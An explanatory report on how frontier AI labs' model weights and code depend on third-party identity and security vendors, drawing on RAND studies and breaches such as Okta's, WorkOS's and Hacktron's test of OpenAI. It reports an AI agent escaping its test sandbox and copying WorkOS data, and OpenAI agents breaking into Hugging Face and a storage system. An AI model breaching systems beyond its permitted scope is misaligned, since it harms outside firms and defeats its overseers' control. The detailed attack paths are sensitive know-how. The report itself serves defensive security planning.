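# Frontier AI developers' dependence on third-party identity and security vendors

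## How access to model weights depends on outside vendors

Frontier AI developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models that are among the most capable available. Like other large companies, they buy much of their security from outside vendors. These vendors verify employees' identities, monitor laptops for intruders, make the physical security keys employees use to log in, and certify the identity of websites. This gives each vendor some control over who can enter a lab's systems. An attacker who breaks into a vendor can gain that control and might use it to copy the lab's model weights, the most valuable thing the attacker could obtain.

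### What model weights are and where they sit

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They hold the result of nearly everything the developer paid for in training: the data, the computing time and the researchers' improvements in method. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy costs far less, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

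A lab cannot reverse the theft of model weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. The thief can run the weights on their own hardware, without the lab's filters or monitoring, and the lab has no way to find and delete every copy. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak is known to have come through a login or security vendor.

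As of October 2026, there is no publicly documented case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights through an identity or security vendor. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Still, the case for concern about vendors has to be based on breaches at other kinds of company, and it is an inference that labs face a similar risk.

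The weights of a large model take up terabytes and are stored in several places at once. The training cluster, a large group of linked processors, saves copies as training proceeds. In the research environment, staff load a finished model to test it or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data). Inference servers, which run the model for users, hold working copies too. Some labs also let another organisation run a model on that organisation's premises. Other copies remain in backups, old training checkpoints and files that somebody meant to delete, which RAND treats as a separate route of attack. The size of the weights helps the defender a little, because terabytes take time to move, monitoring can detect the transfer, and a lab can set an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time.

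### From a laptop to the weights

Labs publish little about how their staff access model weights, so the example below describes a generic working day, with products that are common in companies.

The endpoint agent on a researcher's laptop is security or management software that runs with high privileges. It looks for signs of intrusion and can typically stop programs or lock the machine. The agent takes its updates, and many of its commands, from the vendor's servers. Whoever controls those servers, or the lab's administrator account on them, may be able to run code on every computer running the agent. RAND recounts that in 2022 an attacker tricked his way past Uber's authentication app, used the stolen credentials to enter the company's portal at SentinelOne, an endpoint-security vendor, and ran code on more machines from there.

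The laptop should accept an update to the agent only if the update has a valid digital signature. The publisher computes this signature from the file and a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one byte of the file has changed. Signing programs this way is called code signing. A valid signature shows who signed the program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is harmless. If an intruder plants malicious code at the vendor before the update is signed, the update will still have a valid signature.

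Next the researcher opens the login page. To confirm that the page comes from the right company and not from an impostor on the network, her browser checks a certificate, a small file that ties a website's name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority (CA). Browsers and operating systems come with a list of CAs whose signatures they accept. In general, any CA on the list can sign a certificate for any website, so a lab depends even on CAs it has never done business with.

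The login page belongs to the lab's identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and passes the result to other applications. The researcher types a password and touches a hardware security key. This device holds a private key that, by design, never leaves it, and signs a one-time challenge bound to the address of the site that sent it. A fake login page at another address therefore gets nothing that would work on the real one. The most common second factors, by contrast, can be defeated by slightly more advanced trickery, as RAND notes. The lab relies on the device's manufacturer and on nobody having tampered with the device before it arrived. It also relies on the recovery procedure for people who lose their keys, which is often easier for an attacker to exploit.

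If the login succeeds, the identity provider issues a signed statement of who the researcher is and, usually, which groups she belongs to. The lab's chat service, code repository and document store check the signature and let her in without another password, an arrangement called single sign-on (SSO). Each application then gives her browser a session token, a piece of data that proves she has already logged in. A thief who copies the token can often use it from another computer, and may not need her password or hardware key. The token-signing key, which the identity provider uses to sign its statements, is much more useful to an attacker because whoever holds it can forge a login for any user at any application that accepts the signature.

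This section concerns workforce identity, the login system for the lab's own staff. Users of the lab's products log in through a customer identity system. A breach of that system can expose users' accounts and conversations, but it does not ordinarily give an attacker access to the weights.

To fine-tune a model, the researcher signs in to the research cluster, again through SSO, and submits a job. The cluster's software looks up her permissions and starts the job under a machine account, which reads the weights from storage. A lab can also require multi-party authorization, meaning that two or more people must approve a sensitive action. It can provide an interface that lets a job use the weights without letting the job's owner copy them, since, as RAND points out, most work does not require free access to the whole file. RAND's experts disagreed on how many people should have authorization.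 Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

The storage system released the weights to a machine account acting for a user, and the cluster accepted that user only because the identity provider had confirmed her identity. Although no vendor handled the weights that day, an attacker who can forge the provider's confirmation, or take over the user's laptop after she logs in, may not need to attack the storage system.

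### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's study provides the terms usually used to judge how serious such a path is. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. A vector is a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. The researchers included a vector if an attack using it had been documented, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified to attacks that had stayed secret.

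The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation using each vector was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if further steps were needed. A vendor breach will usually be one step among several, so a high score does not mean that the breach alone would give the attacker the weights.

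RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defines a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. The figures below are upper bounds for a single operation, as reprinted in a follow-up RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Attacker | People, time and budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
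| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
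| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with state resources | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

Each RAND security level (SL) has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for that level. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The benchmarks also show that depending on vendors is compatible with careful security. SL1 includes single sign-on and commercial endpoint security, and SL2 adds hardware security keys for sensitive actions. At SL1, RAND advises organisations to rely on existing products, because products built in-house are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. At higher levels, RAND demands more of vendors and asks for more independent security layers.

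### The vectors that run through vendors

The broader of RAND's two supply chain vectors that directly involve security vendors is "services and equipment the organization uses", which includes security keys, laptops, monitoring tools and chat software. One of RAND's examples is the SolarWinds hack, which reached the Pentagon as well as Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, three companies that supply AI developers. Another is the 2022 breach of Okta, an identity provider, which according to RAND gave a group called Lapsus$ a path to 366 Okta customers. Lapsus$ got in through one of Okta's own vendors. A vendor's vendor is called a fourth party, and an AI lab may not know that it exists.

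RAND lists "vendors with access to information" separately, since these firms can leak a customer's data even if their networks aren't connected to the customer's. It names code-hosting services, consultants who configure servers and contractors who handle security alerts. The standard example is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of background-check records.

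Attackers can also target the access control system itself, which may contain a flaw in its encryption or code, or a deliberate backdoor. For decades the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the products it sold to governments. RAND considers breaking a foundational encryption scheme rare and very expensive. It considers the takeover of an authority that issues credentials more common, and warns that an attacker with such a capability can reuse it thousands of times a year at little cost.

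An attacker can also undermine a protocol by stealing a secret that belongs to someone other than the victim. In 2011 an intruder got into a reseller's account at Comodo, a certificate authority, and could then issue bogus certificates. The same year, a breach of another authority, DigiNotar, exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users without requiring any failure in Google's own login system.

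RAND found little disagreement among the experts behind these entries about attacks on credentials and access control, but widely varying opinions about supply chain attacks. Its scores for a forged login therefore deserve more confidence than its scores for a compromised supplier.

### Three kinds of harm

A vendor breach can lead to stolen model weights, stolen research insights, or a lab losing access to its own systems. Stealing the weights gives the thief a working model immediately. It is also the least likely of the three to result from a vendor breach alone, because the files are large and a lab can place controls around them.

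Unauthorized use of a model is a milder harm than theft of its weights, because the intruder gets the model's abilities but no copy of them. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at an Anthropic contractor used that position to reach Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and shared access with colleagues. The group guessed the model's online location from naming patterns exposed in a breach of Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. The group gained only the ability to send prompts, which Anthropic can withdraw.

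Stealing research insights takes much less effort than stealing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define research insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that advances of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen insight can improve every later model the thief builds, if the thief has the processors, data and engineers to use it. Insights are spread across code, documents and conversations, which single sign-on gives access to. The 20 experts the study consulted rated compromising the software supply chain as feasible even for amateurs.

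Two incidents from 2026 suggest how exposed this material is. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. *AI #192*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat service, by exploiting third-party vulnerabilities. Only the second account describes access through an outside party, and it comes from a commentator rather than Anthropic.

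A lab can also lose access to its own systems. If the identity provider stops working, staff may be unable to log in to anything, including the tools they would use to investigate the failure. A faulty or malicious update to an endpoint agent could disable a large share of the lab's computers. Both RAND studies focus on secrecy rather than availability, so they offer little help in judging how likely such failures are. The risk of being locked out also makes it harder to defend against theft, because the quickest way to stop a breached vendor is to disconnect it, and a lab with no other way to log in will hesitate to do so.

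## Listing the vendors and what each can do

A lab that wants to limit the damage its vendors could cause first needs a list of them. Its finance or legal department probably already keeps one sorted by product, such as identity, endpoint security, chat, and payroll. That list doesn't show how much access each vendor has, and even a minor product can give its maker a great deal. A better list sorts vendors by what an attacker in full control of each one could do inside the lab without breaking in anywhere else.

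### Four powers

Some vendors can declare who a user is. The workforce identity provider can do this for every application that accepts its signed statements. A telephone company that delivers login codes by text message has a weaker form of this power. So does a help-desk contractor who is allowed to reset an employee's login, since a careless or dishonest reset lets a stranger log in as the employee.

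Other vendors can run code on the lab's machines. Endpoint agents are the clearest example, but any program that updates itself from its maker's servers also lets its maker do this, including browser extensions and code editor add-ons.

A vendor may also hold the lab's passwords, private keys, source code, and access tokens. An access token lets one application act for a user in another. Employees often create these tokens by clicking "allow", so the purchasing department never hears of them.

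The remaining power is to sign certificates or software that the lab's systems trust. Certificate authorities and software publishers have this power even if they never connect to the lab's network.

An attacker can often use one of a vendor's powers to gain another. For example, an attacker who uses an endpoint vendor's access to run code on a researcher's laptop can copy her session tokens and act as her, even though the vendor has no authority to declare who a user is. The inventory should therefore record each vendor's direct powers first and then the powers an attacker could gain from them. It should also record which accounts and machines each power reaches and who at the lab can switch it off. It should include powers a vendor has promised not to use, because an intruder at the vendor won't keep that promise.

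Most of this information isn't on invoices, so the security team has to check the applications connected to the identity provider, the software on a standard laptop, the certificate authorities that the lab's machines accept, and the access tokens that staff have granted. OpenAI has automated some of this search. In *The Defender's Window*, its president, Greg Brockman, writes that the company's models continuously search its infrastructure for possible attack paths, including identities with too many privileges and unintended trust between systems. A search like this can find a vendor's account inside the lab, but it can't show who at the vendor has access to that account or which other companies the vendor relies on.

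### An inventory for an invented lab

The table below describes Tern, an invented lab. The last column lists fourth parties.

| Vendor | Declares who a user is | Runs code on Tern's machines | Holds Tern's secrets | Signs what Tern's systems trust | Fourth parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce identity provider | Yes, for all staff | On two servers that synchronise the staff directory | Token-signing key, staff records | Login statements | Cloud host, text-message carriers, support contractor |
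| Endpoint agent | No | On all laptops and the cluster's administration machines | Activity logs, copies of suspicious files | Its own updates | Cloud host, contractor that reviews alerts |
| Hardware key maker | No, but staff logins depend on its devices | No | None, if each device generates its own keys | Statements that a device is genuine | Chip maker, reseller, courier |
| Certificate authority | No, it vouches for websites | No | None, if Tern keeps its own private keys | Website certificates | Resellers that can order certificates |
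| Code host | For automated jobs that log in to the cloud | Through automated builds | Source code, deployment passwords | Identity statements for those jobs | Cloud host, makers of build add-ons |
| SSO vendor for Tern's products | For business customers, and for staff who use the products | No | Customer contacts, connection settings | Login statements to the products | Cloud host, sales-database vendor |
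| Community forum | No | Only on the forum's server | Login tokens of everyone who signed in with a Tern account | No | Makers of image-processing software |

The identity provider and the endpoint agent have the widest reach. The bottom two rows are easier to overlook. Tern's purchasing department would file the forum under marketing, but the forum's server stores tokens that Tern issued, and the damage from a break-in there depends on what those tokens give access to. The SSO vendor for Tern's products serves customers, but Tern's own employees may also log in through it to the products they build.

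Four rows include a cloud host in the last column. If it is the same company each time, one failure there could affect four vendors that Tern had counted as separate.

### Finding the fourth parties

A lab has no contract with its fourth parties and may have to find them through its vendors' privacy documents. Okta (2026), which sells both workforce and customer identity services, publishes a list of sub-processors, the outside companies it allows to handle its customers' personal data. The May 2026 list has nine companies for the standard workforce product. Amazon Web Services hosts it, Google helps detect and investigate attacks, and Splunk and Snowflake analyse and store data. Salesforce runs the system for support requests. SendGrid sends notification emails, and Twilio and TeleSign deliver login codes by text message. The ninth company, a contractor in Romania that is part of Computer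 Generated Solutions, staffs customer support around the clock.

Sorting the same nine vendors by power gives a lab a different view of them. Amazon runs the machines on which Okta decides who a user is, so its power is close to Okta's own. The two text-message companies matter only if the lab lets staff log in with texted codes, and the lab can remove their power by forbidding those codes. The Romanian support staff have no data centres of their own, but Okta states that they may access the data centres it uses at Amazon and Salesforce while they help customers. Support contractors deserve attention because Okta's 2022 breach began at one of its vendors.

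Buying an extra feature can add a fourth party. Okta's tool for managing privileged accounts brings in MongoDB and Datadog, and a log-analysis feature sends data to a Google AI service. Auth0, Okta's product for customer logins, has a separate list that includes Microsoft and Cloudflare, so a lab that buys both products needs two rows in its inventory. Okta's version for the US military and the most sensitive government work has six sub-processors, with no text-message companies and no Romanian support team. A private lab may not be able to buy that version, but Okta evidently can run its service with fewer sub-processors.

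Customers with a data-processing agreement can ask Okta to email them about new sub-processors, and then have ten business days to object. If Okta can't offer them, within 30 days, a reasonable way to avoid using the new sub-processor, they may cancel the affected service. Cancelling at such short notice is hardly practical for a lab whose staff log in to everything through Okta.

These lists cover companies that process personal data, so they may omit other suppliers that could introduce malicious code. For example, the author of a code library inside Okta's product, or the maker of a tool Okta uses to build it, may not process any personal data. The lab has to ask about these suppliers separately.

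News of a breach at a vendor's own supplier can take days to reach the vendor's customers, as happened in November 2026 with Fireworks AI, a maker of AI infrastructure. Notion, a service for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run some of its AI features. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Fireworks warned its partners of an intrusion on 2 November, initially believing that only artificial test data was involved. Notion cut the connection the next morning. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real records might have leaked, the two companies had a confirmed list on 8 November, and Notion began telling its customers the day after. The leak affected fewer than 1% of workspaces and most records carried no names, but the text of users' questions to the AI was intact, including any passwords or keys they had pasted in. A company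 that kept its documents in Notion would have had Notion in its inventory, but would have learned about Fireworks a week after the first warning to partners.

### What is public about real labs

At least three identity vendors have a documented connection to OpenAI, each at a different date. In October 2023 Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, counted OpenAI among "a few dozen" AI companies that used Okta, according to Axios' *Why Okta is a go-to cybersecurity tool for AI startups*. OpenAI had been a customer for about three years and had changed which Okta tools it used. Many of the AI companies bought Okta's customer identity product, and Axios did not report what OpenAI used for its own staff. McKinnon said that start-ups find Okta easy to adopt when they are very small, and that it then grows with them. A lab may therefore still depend on a vendor it chose before it had valuable assets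 to protect.

OpenAI later adopted software from Ory, which makes open-source identity systems, for logins to its products. According to a case study by Ory, OpenAI bought a licence for the Ory Hydra program and wanted to run the login system itself, which most vendors would not allow. The version online in late November 2026 gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. The case study is advertising, but it quotes an OpenAI engineering manager by name.

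OpenAI runs Ory's software itself, which changes Ory's entry in the inventory. Ory doesn't need to operate the servers that decide who a user is, so an intruder at Ory can't simply issue false logins from them. Ory still writes the code that runs on those servers, and a malicious update could have the same result, though OpenAI can inspect an update first and choose when to install it. Cockroach Labs, which makes the database used with Ory's software, needs its own entry. An earlier edition of Ory's case study advertises the option of starting with a self-run system and moving to a hosted one later. That move would give Ory the power to decide who a user is.

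WorkOS, which sells login features to software companies, has a connection to both OpenAI and Anthropic. A service such as WorkOS's links a business's identity provider to ChatGPT or Claude so that employees can sign in with their normal company login. OpenAI's *SSO Overview*, in a copy from June 2026, refers customers to WorkOS's website for the full list of identity providers they can connect. This strongly suggests that WorkOS handles the connections, although OpenAI doesn't say so outright. The evidence for Anthropic is more direct. *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's own list as of 10 June 2026 from the tracking service StackPosture, gives WorkOS as the vendor for security and single sign-on in Claude for Work and the Claude Developer Platform. The other 17 entries include Cloudflare, which routes traffic, three cloud providers (Google, Amazon and Microsoft), and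 support contractors in South Africa and Canada.

Security incidents have revealed the names of other vendors. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had engaged the security company CrowdStrike as an outside adviser after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CrowdStrike also sells an endpoint agent, but its advisory work does not show that OpenAI runs that agent on its computers. The same month, OpenAI's researchers disclosed that one of the company's models had found and exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a third-party system for storing software files, within the infrastructure for cybersecurity tests, as described in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

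Nearly all of this evidence concerns customer identity, because companies that handle customers' data usually have to tell those customers which outside firms see it. Labs have no similar duty to name the vendors that handle their researchers' logins or monitor their laptops. They also have a good reason not to, since attackers could use a published list to choose which companies to break into. As a result, outsiders can't tell how many labs depend on the same workforce vendor. They can see that more than one lab uses WorkOS only because it serves the labs' customers.

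None of this can be assumed to apply to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google's position may differ because it sells an identity service itself. OpenAI includes Google Workspace among the identity providers that its business customers commonly connect.

### The WorkOS incident

On 25 October 2026 an AI agent got into an internal tool at WorkOS. The agent belonged to a security researcher who was using ARTEX to measure hacking ability. ARTEX is a program in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in once a person has set the goal. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent had escaped its isolated test environment, and the researcher had not meant it to touch WorkOS.

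The tool let sales and other customer-facing staff look up accounts, and combined records from WorkOS's sales database, support system and conversations with customers. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger protections, but not this one. It named four gaps:

- The tool's programming interface was open to the internet, so anyone who found it could send it requests.
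- The interface accepted a weak, predictable credential that developers were supposed to use only on their own machines.
- Nothing limited the number or speed of requests. On 30 October the agent copied records in bulk.
- Monitoring raised no alarm in time. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on 30 October, after the copying had ended and five days after the agent first got in.

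WorkOS closed public access to the tool that day. By the end of 31 October, it had replaced the credentials for the connected services and restricted access to all its internally developed tools. It published a first notice on 2 November. The researcher read about the incident and came forward with timestamps and details of the requests, which WorkOS and an independent forensics firm matched against WorkOS's logs. WorkOS published the explanation on 6 November.

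The agent had obtained names, phone numbers, job titles and account histories, along with summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers. It also obtained data on how customers used WorkOS's products and whether their login connections were working. A limited number of support messages contained email addresses of customers' own users. The researcher told WorkOS that they had deleted everything and shared none of it. The forensics firm confirmed who was responsible and which systems were affected, but WorkOS cites only the researcher's word for the deletion.

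WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence that anyone had accessed application data or the production services, which handle logins. By that account, the agent never gained WorkOS's power to declare who a user is. The data it took would mainly help with deception, and WorkOS warned customers that an attacker could use details from past conversations to make a false request look real. For example, someone who knows which engineer at a lab manages the login connection, and what went wrong with it last month, can pose convincingly as WorkOS support. The notice does not name any affected customers, so it does not show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's records were among those copied.

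The intrusion was an accident, but attackers also use ARTEX deliberately. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that they adopted it within weeks of its release in July 2026. One group, which Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used it when it compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service, and tried to log in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The security company Wiz has since seen the group target other IT and software vendors to reach their customers' data. WorkOS now blocks internet access to all its internal tools and runs ARTEX against its own public systems.

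Questions about WorkOS's login service would not have uncovered the weakness. A vendor's row in a lab's inventory therefore needs to cover both the system that gives the vendor its power and the vendor's other systems that hold information about the lab. Those other systems may be older and less well guarded.

### Hacktron's test of OpenAI

The three Hacktron AI researchers who reached OpenAI's private code in July 2026 started with its community forum, which runs on Discourse, a third-party platform that few people would call a security product. Discourse passed certain uploaded photos to ImageMagick, a conversion program that relied on a code library called libheif. According to the Argentine broadcaster C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude*, the forum's copy of libheif lacked several security fixes that its developers had already made. The researchers exploited the flaw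 with a specially prepared image, which let them run code on the forum's server.

Control of the forum mattered because people could sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts, and each sign-in produced a token with more permissions than a forum needs. The token also opened the person's accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the forum's users were OpenAI employees. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* reports that one of them had connected Codex to the company's account at GitHub, a code-hosting service. The researchers told Codex to open a pull request (a proposed code change) in an internal OpenAI repository. They kept the change harmless and went no further.

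Accounts differ on how much access this gave the researchers. TechRadar reports full access to the repository. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports the researchers' statement that they did not study or download source code, and C5N adds that OpenAI's later review found limited reads of metadata and of records of past changes. The pull request proves that an outsider could propose a change under an employee's name, but not that OpenAI would have approved and run it. The published accounts describe no access to model weights.

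The work took less than three days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped to find the flaw but could not produce a working attack. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, produced one within hours. The team used a version with fewer restrictions that Anthropic offers to approved security professionals. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*) that he would have needed two to three months without Claude. The team also tried the libheif flaw on other companies, including Slack, Zoom and Meta. TechRadar quotes the researchers as saying the whole two-month project cost under $3,000 in model use and that, as far as they knew, only Shopify had noticed them.

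OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report. It told CBS News that it had narrowed the permissions of the forum's tokens and revoked the affected ones. Discourse issued its own fix on 28 July. 李's *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了* reports that Hacktron insisted the step from the forum to employees' accounts was a separate flaw in OpenAI's identity system, for which Discourse was not responsible. Replacing Discourse with a better-maintained forum would have removed one way in, but a break-in at any other site holding tokens with the same excessive permissions could have had the same result.

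The researchers reported their findings through OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and received $6,500. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) explains that the payment covered only the flaw in the login system, because the forum was formally outside the bounty's scope. Anyone compiling an inventory by product makes the same mistake if they leave out a minor website whose server holds keys to employees' accounts.

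### When employees are also customers

A breach of a lab's customer identity system can reach what its workforce identity system protects. Hacktron did this at OpenAI without any reported break-in at the company's workforce identity provider. The employee had given Codex, a product that OpenAI sells to customers, standing permission to act in the company's GitHub account, so whoever controlled the employee's Codex account had that permission too. According to 李's report, such accounts can also be connected to Slack, email and file storage.

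This kind of connection is probably common at a lab that uses its own products. In December 2025 OpenAI said that more than 92% of its technical staff used Codex and that Codex reviewed every internal pull request. These figures don't show how many employees had accounts that a forum token could open, because a company can give staff separately managed accounts. Hacktron found at least one exposed account.

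OpenAI's repair closed the route through the forum, but an attacker who took over an employee's account another way could still reach the company's code, because a coding agent needs access to that code to be useful. The vendor that handles product logins might offer such a way. If a lab's employees log in to its coding agent through the same SSO service as its business customers, an attacker who controlled that service could impersonate an employee and have the agent open the code repository. This is an inference, because the agent that got into WorkOS did not reach the login service, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to log its staff in this way.

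A lab can check whether a customer-facing vendor is also a workforce identity vendor by tracing the path from the login page to the code for one engineer's account on the lab's own product. If the vendor appears anywhere on that path, the lab should treat it as a workforce identity vendor and include in its row every tool the engineer has connected to the account.

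## Limiting what a breached identity provider can open

A workforce identity provider's power over a lab comes from a short exchange of messages when an employee opens an application. An attacker who breaches the provider can interfere with this exchange at several points, and a defence that works at one point may fail at another.

### How a single sign-on login works

Suppose a researcher at Tern, the invented lab, opens the company's code repository for the first time that day. Four things happen:

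1. The repository finds no valid session for her browser, so it sends the browser to the identity provider with a request to establish who she is.
2. The identity provider checks her. She types her password, and her hardware key signs a one-time challenge.
3. The provider writes a statement of who she is, which company she belongs to, which application the statement is for and when it expires. It signs the statement with its token-signing key, and her browser carries the result, called a token, to the repository.
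4. The repository checks the token and gives her browser a session token, which the browser sends back with every later request.

The software that does the checking in step 4 is called validation code. It typically downloads the provider's public keys from a published address and uses them to confirm the signature. It must also compare the token's other details with the expected values, because a token the provider issued for another company or application has a genuine signature too.

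The provider starts its own session in step 2, which lets the researcher open Tern's chat service ten minutes later without touching her hardware key again. This session is more useful to a thief than the repository's because it can fetch tokens for every application she has permission to use. If she administers Tern's account with the provider, the thief may also be able to change how everyone else at Tern logs in.

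The hardware key is used only in step 2. A thief with a copied session token enters after that check, and the application treats the thief's requests as the researcher's. Someone who can forge tokens starts at step 3. Neither attacker is sent a challenge that a hardware key must sign, so neither needs the key.

A breach of the provider can therefore hurt Tern in three ways. An attacker may be able to use the provider's support and administration tools to change what a user must do in step 2. The attacker may also find session tokens in the provider's files. Finally, a stolen token-signing key or a mistake in the validation code can let an attacker make false statements that applications accept.

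### Support and administration tools

Providers employ support staff to help customers whose logins have stopped working, and these staff may have tools that can look up an account, change its settings or reset its password. An intruder who controls such a tool may not have to pass the login check as it stands, because the tool can weaken it.

Okta's breach of January 2022 began at one of its vendors. Cloudflare, which sells internet infrastructure and security services, investigated its own systems afterwards. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the intruders got into none of Cloudflare's systems, and credits the hardware keys that its staff use to log in. They probably helped because an intruder with a new password would still have faced the key's challenge in step 2.

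That protection would disappear if a support tool could also remove a hardware key from an account or register a new one. A lab should therefore ask its provider what support staff can change, and whether they can enter the lab's account without an administrator's approval. If the provider offers a setting that blocks such access, the lab can keep it on and allow access for a few hours when it needs help. The lab would still rely on the provider to enforce the setting.

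The lab can also watch for the changes themselves. Zaman and colleagues advise Okta's customers to investigate every unexpected change to a password or second factor, along with suspicious actions that support staff started, and to watch for new and reactivated accounts. These alerts arrive after the change, so they're only useful if someone at the lab can reverse it quickly, at any hour.

### Okta's support-system breach of 2023

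In autumn 2023, an intruder got into Okta's customer support system. Customers often attached HAR files, which record the traffic between a browser and a website, to help support staff reproduce faults. These files can include the customer's session token.

Bradbury (2023), Okta's security chief, writes in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the intruder got in through a service account, an account for software rather than a person, which was stored in the support system and could view and update customers' cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser on a work laptop, and the service account's password had been saved to that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely took the password from the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

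The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October and opened files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of Okta's customer base. The intruder used session tokens in those files to take over sessions at five customers. Three of the five, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, sell security products, and each published its own account of the breach.

Okta heard about the problem from its customers, and four of the five involved noticed it before Okta told them. 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling privileged accounts, reported an attack on 2 October, and a third customer reported one on 12 October. Okta warned a fourth on 18 October. Cloudflare, the fifth, found the intruder the same day, more than 24 hours before Okta notified it.

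Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they were searching for the log entries created when someone opens a file from within a support case. The intruder had opened files from the system's general list, which created a different kind of entry. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta found the service account by searching for that address, and disabled the account on 17 October.

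A second gap in the logs probably affected Cloudflare. On 17 October Okta cancelled the session tokens in the files it knew the intruder had taken, but its records did not cover the intruder's final hours. It found the remaining files and cancelled their tokens on 19 October. The intruder used a token against Cloudflare on 18 October, so that token was probably among those cancelled on the 19th.

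The intruder had also taken user details from almost every customer. Paganini (2023), in *Okta reveals additional attackers’ activities in October 2023 Breach*, relays Okta's statement that on 28 September the intruder downloaded a list of all the support system's users. For 99.6% of them the only contact details were a name and an email address, but many were their companies' Okta administrators, so a phisher could use the list to choose targets.

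Okta's chief executive named OpenAI as a customer that same month, but it isn't public whether the list included anyone at OpenAI. The intruder did not enter the separate support systems for customers of Okta's Auth0 product or for its most restricted government customers.

### What 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare saw

The three customers all faced an intruder with a valid administrator session, but they noticed different things and different controls got in the way.

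| | 1Password | BeyondTrust | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | An email about a report that the employee had not requested | An alert about the administrator's account | Activity that its security team detected and traced to Okta |
| What failed for the intruder | Opening the employee's personal dashboard | Opening the administration console | Getting into the production network or customer data |
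| What worked for the intruder | Activating a link to a second identity provider; listing the administrators | Creating a false service account | Using an administrator's session and compromising two employees' accounts |
| What stopped the intruder | Staff removed the link and ended sessions | Staff disabled the account and revoked access | Staff cut off access, while separate controls protected production |

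At 1Password, an IT employee had made a HAR file at Okta's request and uploaded it over hotel Wi-Fi. According to the company's internal *Security Incident report* (2023), in the early hours of 29 September an intruder changed and activated a link between 1Password's Okta account and its Google login system, then requested a list of administrators. Okta automatically emailed the apparent requester, who had not asked for the list and raised the alarm.

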